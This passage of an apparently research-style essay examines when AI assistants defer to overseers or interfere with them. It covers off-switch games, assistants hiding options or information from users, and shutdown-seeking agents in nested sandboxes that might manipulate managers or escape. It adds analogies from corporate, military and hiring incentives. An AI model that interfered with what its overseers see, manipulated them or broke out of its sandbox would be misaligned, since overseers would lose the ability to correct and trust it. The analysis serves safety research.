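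The net gain falls for the fully informed assistant only if the expert trusts its proposals. An expert who ignores what a proposal implies and judges it by the average payoff for experts will refuse even a fix that the assistant knows is good. The fully informed assistant's net gain is then 0.33 again, so the net gain rises and levels off instead of falling. Garber and colleagues consider this behavior realistic, citing experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two about each other.

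#### Requests as signals

These reversals happen partly because a request can carry information. If the assistant asks only about modern code, a user who is asked can infer that the code is modern. Sending the most useful signal may require asking in fewer cases. But such signaling isn't the only cause, since the examples with three versions and with bugs give the same results when the user ignores what a request implies. New information lets the pair run the action in a combination of cases they couldn't pick out before, and reaching the best such combination may require the assistant to defer more often or less often.

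Letting the assistant send messages might seem to remove the need for signals of this sort. With enough different messages to report everything it sees, it can always defer. With too few, it may defer less than if it could send none. Suppose the assistant sees one common situation, 98% of the time, or one of two rare ones, 1% each. The human sees one of four equally likely situations. The entries below are payoffs already multiplied by the probability of what the assistant sees:

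| Human sees | Rare 1 | Rare 2 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The expected payoff is the sum of the entries for which the action goes ahead, divided by four. Without messages, the assistant does best to always defer, and the human agrees only in situation 4, for a payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, the assistant does best to act alone in the common situation and use the messages to tell her which rare one it sees. This gives 9.875, while always deferring gives 9.75 because two situations would have to share a message. With three messages, always deferring gives 10.375. The assistant therefore defers 100% of the time with no messages, 2% with two, and 100% with three. (One entry is 1.5 here but 1 in Garber and colleagues' version. With 1, always deferring would tie with acting alone in the common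 situation when there are two messages.) A manager who reads only a yes-or-no flag on each report limits her assistant to two messages.

Preventing the human from sending messages can also reduce deference. In Garber and colleagues' example, when the human can send one of two messages, the assistant defers in 40% of cases, acts alone in 20% and switches itself off in 40%. When she can't send any, it defers in 20% of cases and switches itself off in the other 80%, but never acts alone. Less deference therefore doesn't always mean more interference, because the assistant may switch itself off instead.

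Asking can also fail because the overseer would let the agent proceed anyway. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way if it grabs an item at high speed, for an expected payoff of −840. Its operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. A safe grab is worth 430, so she expects an average payoff of 49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask and topples the stack. If she understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, the request would make her stop it.

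*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a different remedy for games with partial information. It adds separate terms to the agent's reward, including a penalty tied to whether the off-switch still works, and aims to guarantee that the agent defers even where acting alone would bring a higher shared payoff.

### Hiding information from someone whose goal you share

An assistant can also leave a decision to a person but change what she sees before she makes it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given her more information. They don't call it deception, because somebody who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. They identify three incentives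 for an assistant to interfere on behalf of a person whose goal it shares.

One reason for an assistant to interfere with what its user sees is to pass on what only the assistant knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, so it deletes the incompatible ones and she picks from the rest. This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send her messages freely, though Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them. They also show that whether the deletion counts as interference depends on whether one judges it alone or as part of the assistant's whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions learns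 more from the short list than from the full one. When interference is judged by whole policies, at least one of the best joint policies involves none.

An assistant may also manipulate what a person sees to find out what she wants. Suppose a user must choose between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor, and she cares little about the brand. The assistant will later have to choose for her between a machine built for graphics chips and one built for ordinary processors, and she cares a lot about that choice. By making one of the first two computers look like a graphics machine, the assistant can learn her preference from which one she picks. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences and it can tell her what it knows. She could also use her choice of brand as a code for the type of machine she prefers, but few people would follow such a convention.

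The remaining incentive comes from human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual states which is better and by how much, while a short summary states only which is better. In the model, she chooses each setting with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is its expected value and $\beta$ measures her accuracy, so she errs more often when the difference looks small. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4, so she never has to choose between settings that look only 1 apart.

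| Accuracy $\beta$ | Payoff with manual | Payoff with summary | Gain from hiding detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.601 | 2.395 | −0.206 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 | 0.066 |
| 1.5 | 3.909 | 3.990 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 3.997 | 4.000 | 0.003 |

Here the gain from interference rises and then falls as the overseer, not the agent, becomes more capable. Emmons and colleagues prove that hiding this kind of information never helps a sufficiently inaccurate person. It does help a sufficiently accurate person if the hidden information is only about how much better the best option is, but the gain shrinks towards zero as her accuracy becomes perfect.

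#### An experiment with private information

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of none, some or all of them, and can hide products from the human before she chooses. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. As it knew more, hiding more products became worthwhile, up to a point.

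For a human who always picks the best product she can see, simple averages show why there is a limit:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees nothing | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant hides four products, it in effect makes the choice for the human and wastes everything she knows. Hiding only two or three lets the choice draw on what both of them know. The assistant's incentive to hide something grows with its private information, but hiding a moderate number remains best as long as the human knows something useful.

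When people choose almost at random, the simulation gives a different result from the manual example. The assistant then does best by hiding as many products as possible, because this removes bad options. A summary of the manual leaves both settings available, so an inaccurate user can still pick the wrong one. Whether an assistant gains by interfering with an unreliable overseer therefore depends on whether the interference restricts what she can choose or only what she knows.

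### If the agent has a different goal

The assistants in these games want exactly what the human wants, so when one acts alone or hides something, it does so for her benefit. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in a model may not capture everything she cares about, in which case even the best joint policy could be bad for her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to serve human preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

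An agent can still have an incentive to defer when its goals differ slightly from its overseer's. In the earlier invoice example, the assistant is 80% sure an invoice is valid. If it gains an extra $v$ from every invoice it pays, valid or not, paying without asking is worth $4 + v$ to it. Deferring to a manager who never errs is worth $8 + 0.8v$, which is better until $v$ reaches 20, when the assistant becomes indifferent between paying a fraudulent invoice and leaving it unpaid. Human error reduces how far the goals can diverge before the agent stops deferring. If the manager errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth $6.8 + 0.74v$, and the assistant gains by acting alone once $v$ passes about 10.8.

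An AI can also defer for reasons other than uncertainty about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, with an AI that chooses whether to act or ask and a human who chooses whether to intervene. The AI learns to ask because it is rewarded for asking, so whether it keeps asking in new situations depends on whether those rewards still favour asking.

Remedies for hidden information also work less well when the assistant and the user have different goals. If an aligned assistant can freely tell the user which software versions work, it no longer has a reason to shorten the list of versions. An assistant that wants her to install a particular version can use the same freedom to mislead her in another way. Both assistants may show her the same short list. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they hide something and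 let users override it, but an assistant with a goal of its own may have an incentive to make false disclosures.

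## Goals that make a highly capable agent shut itself down

In the cases so far, an agent with its own goal loses something if it is shut down. Some researchers propose reversing this by making shutdown the agent's first goal and useful work its second. Its developers would put the off-switch where only a very capable agent could reach it. A weak agent would do the work because it couldn't reach the switch, and an agent strong enough to be dangerous would reach it and shut itself down.

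*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can affect. The shutdown button is between the inner and outer walls. Developers make the outer wall as strong as they can, and the inner wall weak enough that any ability that would worry them is enough to get through it. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits, and tell the AI about it. If they worry about manipulation, they can set puzzles about what people think and want, which should be easier than manipulating a real person. The AI does its useful work through a narrow channel, such as text messages.

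*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People offer it shutdown in exchange for work. They might keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and give the agent access once it completes its tasks. But if the agent learns to hack, it will use that skill to try to open the safe.

In Clark's terms, such an agent has a negative standing loss, because it expects to gain when its overseers switch it off. It therefore has no reason to stop them. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may still resist retraining, since an agent that loses its shutdown goal is less likely to be shut down.

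With a second goal, developers have to decide how much each goal should count. Suppose a shutdown is worth 100 to the invoice assistant and a year of paying invoices is worth 10. An assistant that could do twenty times as much work would get 200 from a year of staying on, so it wouldn't shut itself down. The second goal therefore needs a ceiling below the value of shutdown. Giving shutdown absolute priority would also make a highly capable assistant shut itself down, but then any chance of breaking out, however small, would outweigh all the invoices, and the assistant would never do any work. Conitzer thinks developers can set up the goals so that the AI does best to give up trying to break out after a short while. With values of 100 and 10 and 250 working days in a year, a day spent trying to break out is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 1 in 2,250.

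### Rewards below zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) presents an earlier version of the idea using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will make no more observations and take no more actions. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward for ever.

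Whether death is attractive then depends on whether the other rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with an environment where, at each step, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but half the time the risky one kills the agent before it receives the reward. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards keeps the risky action's reward 1 higher than the safe one's, but always playing safe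 is then worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the risky policy becomes better. Subtracting a constant from every reward makes no difference to an agent that can't die, because it loses the same amount whatever it does.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that AIXI's shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. The argument about negative rewards doesn't depend on such a match, because designers can explicitly add a death state with zero reward to the model.

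An agent with negative rewards seeks death at every level of capability, and its capability only determines whether it can kill itself. Martin and colleagues suggest that such an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They warn that the agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

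### Which ability comes first

The design works only if every dangerous ability lets the agent shut itself down before it can do harm. Suppose the invoice assistant's capability is a number from 0 to 100. It can reach the shutdown button at one threshold and manipulate the manager into switching it off at another. Attempting manipulation lowers its utility by 5 and, above the manipulation threshold, works 80% of the time. If the attempt fails, the assistant takes its next best option. The net gain from manipulation is measured against the assistant's best alternative, which may be pressing the button.

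| Capability | Button at 40, manipulation at 60: best choice | Net gain from manipulating | Manipulation at 40, button at 60: best choice | Net gain from manipulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Work | −5 | Work | −5 |
| 40 to 60 | Press the button | −5 | Manipulate the manager | 67 |
| Above 60 | Press the button | −5 | Press the button | −5 |

The 67 is $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 10 - 5 = 77$ minus the 10 the assistant would get by working. If the assistant becomes able to reach the button before it becomes able to manipulate, it never gains by manipulating. If it becomes able to manipulate first, the net gain rises and then falls, and the range from 40 to 60 is dangerous. Tests of assistants below 40 and above 60 would give the same results in both cases.

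The strongest assistant has no incentive to manipulate the manager because it has a better option, just as bypass displaced manipulation in the earlier example. Here the better option, shutting itself down, is harmless. The strongest assistant is no more honest than the moderately strong one and would be just as good at fooling the manager. Whether the incentive rises and then falls depends on the order in which the options become available, which overseers can partly control by deciding how hard the button is to reach.

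Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes making the task easiest for the AI, shutting itself down harder, and killing people harder still. But real AIs are better at some things than others. An assistant might score 30 at hacking and 70 at persuasion. If it can reach the button only by hacking, it is persuasive enough to be dangerous but can't shut itself down. Designers therefore have to think of every dangerous ability and give each its own route to the button. Conitzer suggests that one route might cover several abilities, since an AI that can manipulate people could perhaps get someone to visit the web page.

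Conitzer represents an AI by a list of such scores and gives an informal theorem. Developers will never create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous list of scores, there is another list with lower scores throughout for which four things are true:

- An AI with those lower scores, or any higher ones, can break out of the inner sandbox.
- At some point the developers try an AI whose scores lie between the two lists, and they finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
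- That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is by contradiction. If the developers had created a dangerous AI, they would already have tried a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there.

The theorem relies on a weaker AI to press the button as a warning, so the dangerous one doesn't have to. It therefore assumes that capability doesn't increase in large jumps. If pressing the button requires a capability of 40 and manipulation requires 60, developers who go straight from an assistant at 35 to one at 70 get no warning, and they have to hope that the new assistant prefers the button to manipulation. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and presents them mainly to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

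### Getting people to press the button

The best-known objection is that an agent that wants to be shut down may manipulate people into shutting it down, as Thornley's first theorem would predict. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the AI safety research institute MIRI, summarises a report in which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong looked for designs that give an agent no incentive to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button.

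The agent may not need much skill to get itself shut down. The assistant could pay fraudulent invoices until the manager switched it off. In Clark's comparison, the risk of provoking a shutdown deters an agent from interfering, but this agent's goal is to be shut down. So the dangerous range could begin at a very low level of capability, although a weak agent can't do much damage.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can learn from this kind of failure. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, developers can restart it in an environment where that doesn't benefit it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest answering misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI running but with too little computing power to keep manipulating anyone. If a slow shutdown were worth only 5 to the assistant, attempting manipulation would be worth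 $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 - 5 = 1$, and working would be better. But the manager can respond this way only if she recognises the misbehaviour. If the assistant persuades her that a cheaper system would do the job, she will retire it in the ordinary way and it will get the full 100.

In an earlier draft, Goldstein and Robinson also proposed separate buttons for a "happy" shutdown, which the AI wants, and a "sad" one, which it wants to avoid. People could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad shutdown. But overseers would then again have a way to make the AI worse off, which would give it a reason to interfere with the sad button.

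They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only while testing the development process, and then deploying agents with other goals. Users would be safe from this kind of manipulation, but the deployed agents would not shut themselves down if they became dangerous.

Soares and colleagues prefer to balance an agent's goals so that it doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this avoids the manipulation problem, but think the exact balance would be considerably harder to train than a simple desire to shut down. Indifference can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad criticises a related design, by Cullen and colleagues, that trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. In a small game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, a neutral agent extends the game only half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average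 than an agent that always does. Thorstad would also allow agents to encourage a shutdown in some cases, because that may be desirable when their own actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Harmful ways of shutting down

In Conitzer's example, an agent could shut itself down by blowing up the world. It could also first create other powerful AIs to make sure that the shutdown worked. Goldstein and Robinson think such precautions are less likely with this goal than with others. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips may go on counting them forever in case it made a mistake, while one that has shut down can't do anything. An agent trying to shut down also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it knows it is still running. Trying to disempower people before its first shutdown attempt would be risky because they might prevent it, so simply trying to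 shut down is more reliable.

Whether this reply works depends on what the agent expects to happen after it shuts down. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown may set up defences to protect itself while it is off. An agent that never wants to run again has a reason to act against anyone who might restart it. A commenter on *mr meeseeks as an ai capability tripwire*, a forum post that proposes a similar design, argues that the agent's best strategy would be to build a successor that kills everyone and then shuts itself down. Failed attempts to shut down could also push an agent towards drastic methods. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI grows more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it never observes the evidence to the contrary. A shutdown-seeking agent that reasoned this way might conclude after a few failures that the button doesn't work.

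Conitzer's main remedy is to make the button so quick and reliable that no other method is worth the trouble. Conitzer also suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down. An agent whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to do so without shutting down, and one whose only goal is to shut down may use any means. Even with the combined goal, an agent might first help similar AIs to shut down, if it took its own choice as evidence that they would do the same for it. Adding "without outside help from other AIs" to the goal might prevent that.

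### Restarts and dependence

A shutdown protects people only if the developers treat it as a warning. They may instead restart the system with the button a little harder to reach. Suppose an assistant can reach the button at a capability level of 40 and manipulate people at 60, and the developers raise the first threshold by 10 after every shutdown. After three shutdowns, the assistant needs a level of 70 to reach the button, so assistants between 60 and 70 can manipulate people but can't shut themselves down. Conitzer fears that competition could drive developers to restart systems this way, and accepts a restart only after they have studied what happened and learned something that justifies it.

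The law does little to prevent hasty restarts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it may start again.

If a safety valve stays closed for years, people may come to depend on the AI, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to reach the button. They could go back to a slightly weaker AI if the damage wasn't too immediate. But if the AI got out because of a widely publicised discovery, weaker AIs may now be able to get out too. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

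### Whether training would instil the goal

Goldstein and Robinson suggest rewarding an agent in training each time it presses a shutdown button. They acknowledge that it might learn to value pressing the button itself, and disable the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing. It might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent could come to value the steps that lead towards shutdown, and stay on to keep taking them. Using only negative rewards, as in the AIXI model, might instil the goal more firmly, but that result assumes the agent already maximises reward.

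Language models add a complication because a goal stated in a prompt can conflict with what the model learned earlier. Conitzer gives the example of a model that has learned to complete every objective it receives. If told to shut down or, failing that, to do some work, it might postpone the shutdown until it had done the work as well as possible, perhaps making major changes to the world along the way.

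A failure of training would be hard to notice, because an assistant that never presses the button may be too weak to reach it, or may be able to reach it but not want to press it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a dangerous AI could also behave well in tests to get released. Existing shutdown tests wouldn't settle whether training had failed. *ShutdownMod* (2026) checks whether agents comply once a shutdown request arrives, and notes that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant. An agent that manipulated its operator into making the request would also count as fully compliant.

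Neither Conitzer nor Goldstein and Robinson report an experiment, so whether training can produce a lasting wish for shutdown remains open. A commenter on the *mr meeseeks* post argues that developers with enough control to instil this goal without harmful side effects could instead make an AI care directly about a useful task. According to the post, however, "shut yourself down" is a far simpler goal than human values or a general willingness to accept correction. Another commenter objects on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist.

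## Evidence from managers, armies and job candidates

People have long held positions like the invoice assistant's. Company managers answer to shareholders, who can vote them out or sell to a buyer who will replace them. Armies answer to governments, and job candidates depend on an interviewer's opinion. Researchers have modelled, and in some cases measured, how each group's behaviour changes with its position or ability. Several of the resulting curves switch between rising and falling, although none of them plots an incentive to interfere with an overseer.

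### Managers who own shares

A manager who owns no shares loses nothing when she spends the company's money on perks or empire-building. The more shares she owns, the more of the cost she bears, so her interests move closer to those of the other shareholders. But shares also bring votes, and a manager with enough influence can prevent her own dismissal, which economists call entrenchment.

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, looked for both effects in 371 large US firms in 1980. They measured each firm's value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the cost of replacing its physical assets, which averaged 0.85. After adjusting for industry, size, debt, and spending on research and advertising, they found that Q changed with the board's stake as follows:

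| Share of the firm owned by its board | Change in Q for each extra percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | +0.062 |
| 5 to 25% | −0.016 |
| Above 25% | +0.008 |

A firm whose board owned 5% of its shares had a Q about 0.3 higher than a similar firm whose board owned almost nothing. At 25% ownership, that advantage had disappeared, and Q didn't return to its earlier peak until the board owned about 65%.

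Morck and colleagues suggest that shared interest raises a firm's value over the whole range of ownership, while entrenchment grows mostly between 5% and 25% and then levels off, because managers are already about as safe as they can be. An earlier study by Weston found no hostile takeover of a firm in which insiders owned more than 30%. If Morck and colleagues are right, managers with 60% of the shares are about as hard to dismiss as managers with 25%, but they lose more by running the firm badly.

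The evidence for the final rise is thin, because only 52 of the 371 boards owned more than 25%. Morck and colleagues also had little theoretical basis for where the slope should change, and chose 5% and 25% mainly because those points fitted the data best. They doubted that incentives alone could raise Q by 0.3 over the first five percentage points of ownership. Successful firms may pay their managers more in shares. The fall after 5% puzzled them too, since a stake of 5% to 10% is probably too small to win a contested vote. They thought it more likely that managers with large stakes also have other sources of security, such as long tenure or being the founder.

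They tested the last of these. When a member of the founding family was one of the top two officers, Q was 0.147 lower among firms incorporated before 1950 and 0.467 higher among younger firms. One explanation is that founders bring valuable talent to a young firm, while in an old one they or their descendants are hard to remove.

Firm value is a poor measure of interference because it can rise as managers interfere more. In a theory by the economist René Stulz, managers who own more shares can resist a takeover more effectively, which forces bidders to offer shareholders a higher price. This obstruction raises firm value, which falls only once the managers' stake is so large that bidders are unlikely to succeed.

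Resistance to takeovers is closer to our question. Morck and colleagues cite Walkling and Long's finding that the more money officers stood to make from a bid, the less likely they were to resist it. This fits Carlsmith's point that an agent may cooperate because it gets more by doing so. The finding doesn't show how resistance changes as managers become more influential.

### Larger samples and reverse causation

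McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional Evidence on Equity Ownership and Corporate Value*, used much larger samples: 1,173 firms in 1976 and 1,093 in 1986. They found that Q rose to a single peak, when insiders owned 49.4% of the shares in the first sample and 37.6% in the second, then fell gently. At 75% ownership, Q was still higher than at zero ownership.

The equation behind these figures has one squared term, so its curve can turn only once and could not show a rise, a fall and another rise. McConnell and Servaes therefore also tried the three ranges from the 1988 study. Q again rose as ownership increased to 5%, but it didn't fall between 5% and 25%, and it hardly changed above 25%. The earlier pattern didn't appear among the larger half of their firms either. They also mention a study of 134 firms by Hermalin and Weisbach, in which value rose until current and former chief executives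 owned 1%, fell until 5%, rose until 20% and then fell. In all three studies, value rose at the lowest levels of ownership, but the patterns above that mostly differ.

All of this assumes that managers' share ownership affects a firm's value. The economist Harold Demsetz objected that competition leads each firm to the ownership arrangement that suits it. If so, comparing firms with different levels of ownership doesn't show what would happen to one firm if its managers bought more shares.

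*Why are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?* (Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues, 2018) gives the strongest reason to take this objection seriously. Its sample has more than 50,000 observations, each of one firm in one year between 1988 and 2015, and includes many smaller firms that earlier studies left out. Across the whole sample, firms were worth less the more their managers owned, until ownership reached about 46%, and few firms had much more than that. Among only the 500 largest firms by sales, the hump reappeared, with its peak at about 25%.

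They explain the difference by what happens after a firm first sells shares to the public. Managers start with more shares than they want to keep, because so much of their wealth is in one company. If the firm does well, its shares become easy to trade and the managers sell. If it struggles, few people want the shares, so the managers have to keep them. Success therefore leads to both a high Q and low ownership by managers, even if ownership doesn't affect how they behave.

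Several of their results support this account. Firms whose managers had reduced their stakes the most were worth more. The negative relationship between managers' stakes and firm value was strong among firms whose shares had usually been hard to trade, and absent where shares had usually been easy to trade. After reforms in the late 1990s made Nasdaq shares cheaper to trade, managers' stakes in the affected firms fell. Stulz, whose theory had predicted a hump, is one of Fabisik's co-authors.

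A company could make the same mistake with AI agents. Suppose it gives invoice assistants wider access only after a year without incidents. The assistants with the most influence would then have the cleanest records because the company selected them for those records, but it might conclude that influence makes them safer. To learn how access affects their incentive to manipulate overseers, the company would have to give otherwise identical assistants different levels of access and compare them.

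### Armies and the governments that need them

Dictators usually leave everyday repression to the police, but the police can't suppress an uprising of tens of thousands of people. For that a dictator needs soldiers, and whatever enables them to defeat the opposition also enables them to overthrow the dictator. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013) models the resulting bargain and concludes that the army is most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the masses is intermediate. The government plays the role of the overseer, and the army's influence depends on how badly the government needs it.

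Knowt's *Contracting on Violence*, a set of study notes on the article, sets out the model. The government faces a threat of size $R$ and gives the army resources $r$. The army then defeats the threat with probability

$$\frac{r}{r + R}.$$

More resources also make a coup more likely to succeed. The two sides compromise: the government may follow its favourite policy in some circumstances but must follow the army's in others. Because the army can't be sure which circumstances hold, the government is tempted to cheat, and the army has reason to suspect cheating even when there is none.

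If the threat from the masses is small, the government needs only a small army, which would gain nothing by attempting a coup. If the threat is somewhat larger, the government deliberately keeps the army too weak to make a coup worthwhile, and accepts more danger from the masses. Beyond a certain threshold that danger is too great, so the government strengthens the army and a coup becomes possible. A coup is most likely just past this threshold, where it could succeed but might well fail, so the threat of one doesn't reliably stop the government from cheating.

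A simplified example with invented figures shows why intervention then becomes less likely. Suppose keeping the bargain is worth 1 to the government, while cheating is worth 1.25 if the government stays in power and 0 if a coup succeeds. The government would always cheat if the army never responded to a suspicious policy. But if the army always responded, with a reasonable chance of success, the government would never cheat, and the army would be attacking a government that had kept its word. The two sides are in balance when cheating carries a 20% chance of losing power, because the government then gains nothing by cheating.

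| Chance that a coup succeeds | How often the army responds to a suspicious policy | Chance that a cheating government loses power |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% |

The stronger army attempts fewer coups because each attempt is more dangerous to the government. It has not become more loyal.

Governments that depend entirely on their armies give in to them with almost no resistance. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, calls this "military tutelage" and gives the example of Cuba. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the army's budget and vetoed a bill that would have expanded its role in rural schools. The army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress expected a coup if it refused, so it complied, and the next president did what the army wanted for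 the rest of the decade.

The army didn't need to take away the government's formal powers, because it could decide how the government used them. Instead of removing the government, it was now doing something closer to manipulating it. Anyone who counted only coups would have grouped Cuba under Gómez's successor with countries whose armies stayed out of politics.

Tunisia was such a country. Its presidents kept the army small and poorly equipped, and relied on the police and internal security services. That protected them from a coup, but when mass protests overwhelmed those services, the army's chief of staff refused to help and President Ben Ali fled in January 2011. Pakistan illustrates the risky middle, where both sides test how far they can go. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif won a public confrontation with his army chief in 1998 and forced him to resign. A year later, Sharif was less popular,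 and when he tried to dismiss the next army chief, Pervez Musharraf, the army deposed him.

To test the model, Svolik collected data on 738 authoritarian leaders in 139 countries between 1946 and 2002. According to Knowt, the army helped bring 291 of them to power and took part in the exit of 248. Since nobody can observe the threat from the masses directly, Svolik used economic inequality as a proxy. Svolik then estimated how the probability of intervention varied with inequality, adjusting for income, growth, trade, wars, ethnic divisions and other differences between countries. As inequality rose, intervention first became more likely and then less likely. This pattern was statistically significant and held for different measures of inequality and intervention.

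That is better evidence for a hump than the studies of firms, because it records actual interventions and tests a prediction that the model had made. But many figures for inequality were missing, so Svolik had to estimate them from the others. The most equal countries were also communist ones, whose governments may have controlled their armies for reasons unrelated to a low threat. Inequality may also be a weak guide to the danger of a coup. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) notes that studies of earlier coups against democracies found mixed evidence about the importance of inequality.

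In the model, a larger threat leads the government to strengthen the army, but real armies often keep power they gained under earlier rulers, so even a perfect measure of the threat would not measure the army's influence. The hump also covers only open intervention, and the army's influence over policy may keep growing after coups become rare, as it did in Cuba.

### Candidates who don't try to impress

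Middling candidates sometimes work harder to impress an evaluator than the best ones do. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (1998), in *Too Cool for School?*, call the restraint of the best candidates countersignalling. In their example, a job candidate decides whether to mention having good grades from school. Candidates of low, medium and high ability are equally common, and are worth 100, 600 and 900 to the employer. Low-ability candidates didn't get good grades, and would lose 600 on average by claiming they did, because the interviewer checks. Medium- and high-ability candidates did get good grades, and lose nothing by mentioning them.

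The interviewer also hears from a former boss, who always recommends the best candidates, never recommends the worst, and recommends half of those in between. If the interviewer believes that only middling candidates mention their grades, each candidate can expect the following:

| Ability | Mentions good grades | Says nothing | Net gain from mentioning them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 100 | −100 |
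| Medium | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| High | 600 | 900 | −300 |

A middling candidate who says nothing is equally likely to be taken for one of the best or one of the worst, which is worth 500 on average, so mentioning the grades is safer and worth more. The best candidate knows that the recommendation will be good, so mentioning the grades would only make the interviewer think less of her. These choices make the interviewer's belief correct.

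The net gain here changes sign twice, even though the general version of the model assumes that signalling, and each extra bit of it, is always easier for more able people. Economists often rely on this assumption to get single crossing, where the net gain changes sign at most once. It isn't enough here because the benefit of signalling also depends on what else the interviewer knows.

Feltovich and colleagues tested whether people would behave this way in eight sessions with 16 participants each, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, participants drew a skill level, chose a good or a bad grade, and then learned whether they had passed a separate test. Their pay was the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and test result, minus the cost of the grade. In half the sessions, everyone had an even chance of passing, whatever their skill. In the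 other half, highly skilled participants always passed, those with medium skill passed half the time, and the least skilled always failed.

To make countersignalling harder to produce, the experimenters gave highly skilled participants a bonus of 25 points for choosing a good grade. When the test was informative, a bad grade would still earn them more than a good one (900 points versus 765) if everyone else behaved as the theory predicts. At first, participants played almost identically whether or not the test was informative. Over the rounds, highly skilled participants learned to choose bad grades often when the test was informative, and almost never did so when it wasn't.

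This is direct evidence that people can learn a hump-shaped pattern of behaviour, in a setting where the experimenters set every payoff. But signalling doesn't have to mislead anyone. The middling candidate who mentions her grades gives the interviewer true and useful information. An invoice assistant that volunteers its accurate error rate does the same for its overseers.

The result is relevant to manipulation only in what it shows about independent information. If the manager can see from the bank's statements that an excellent assistant makes few errors, the assistant may gain nothing by polishing its Friday report, while a middling one still might. But she can't infer from a plain report that the assistant is excellent, because in the model the best and worst candidates both say nothing, and the interviewer can tell them apart only by the recommendation.

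## What tests of AI models show across capability levels

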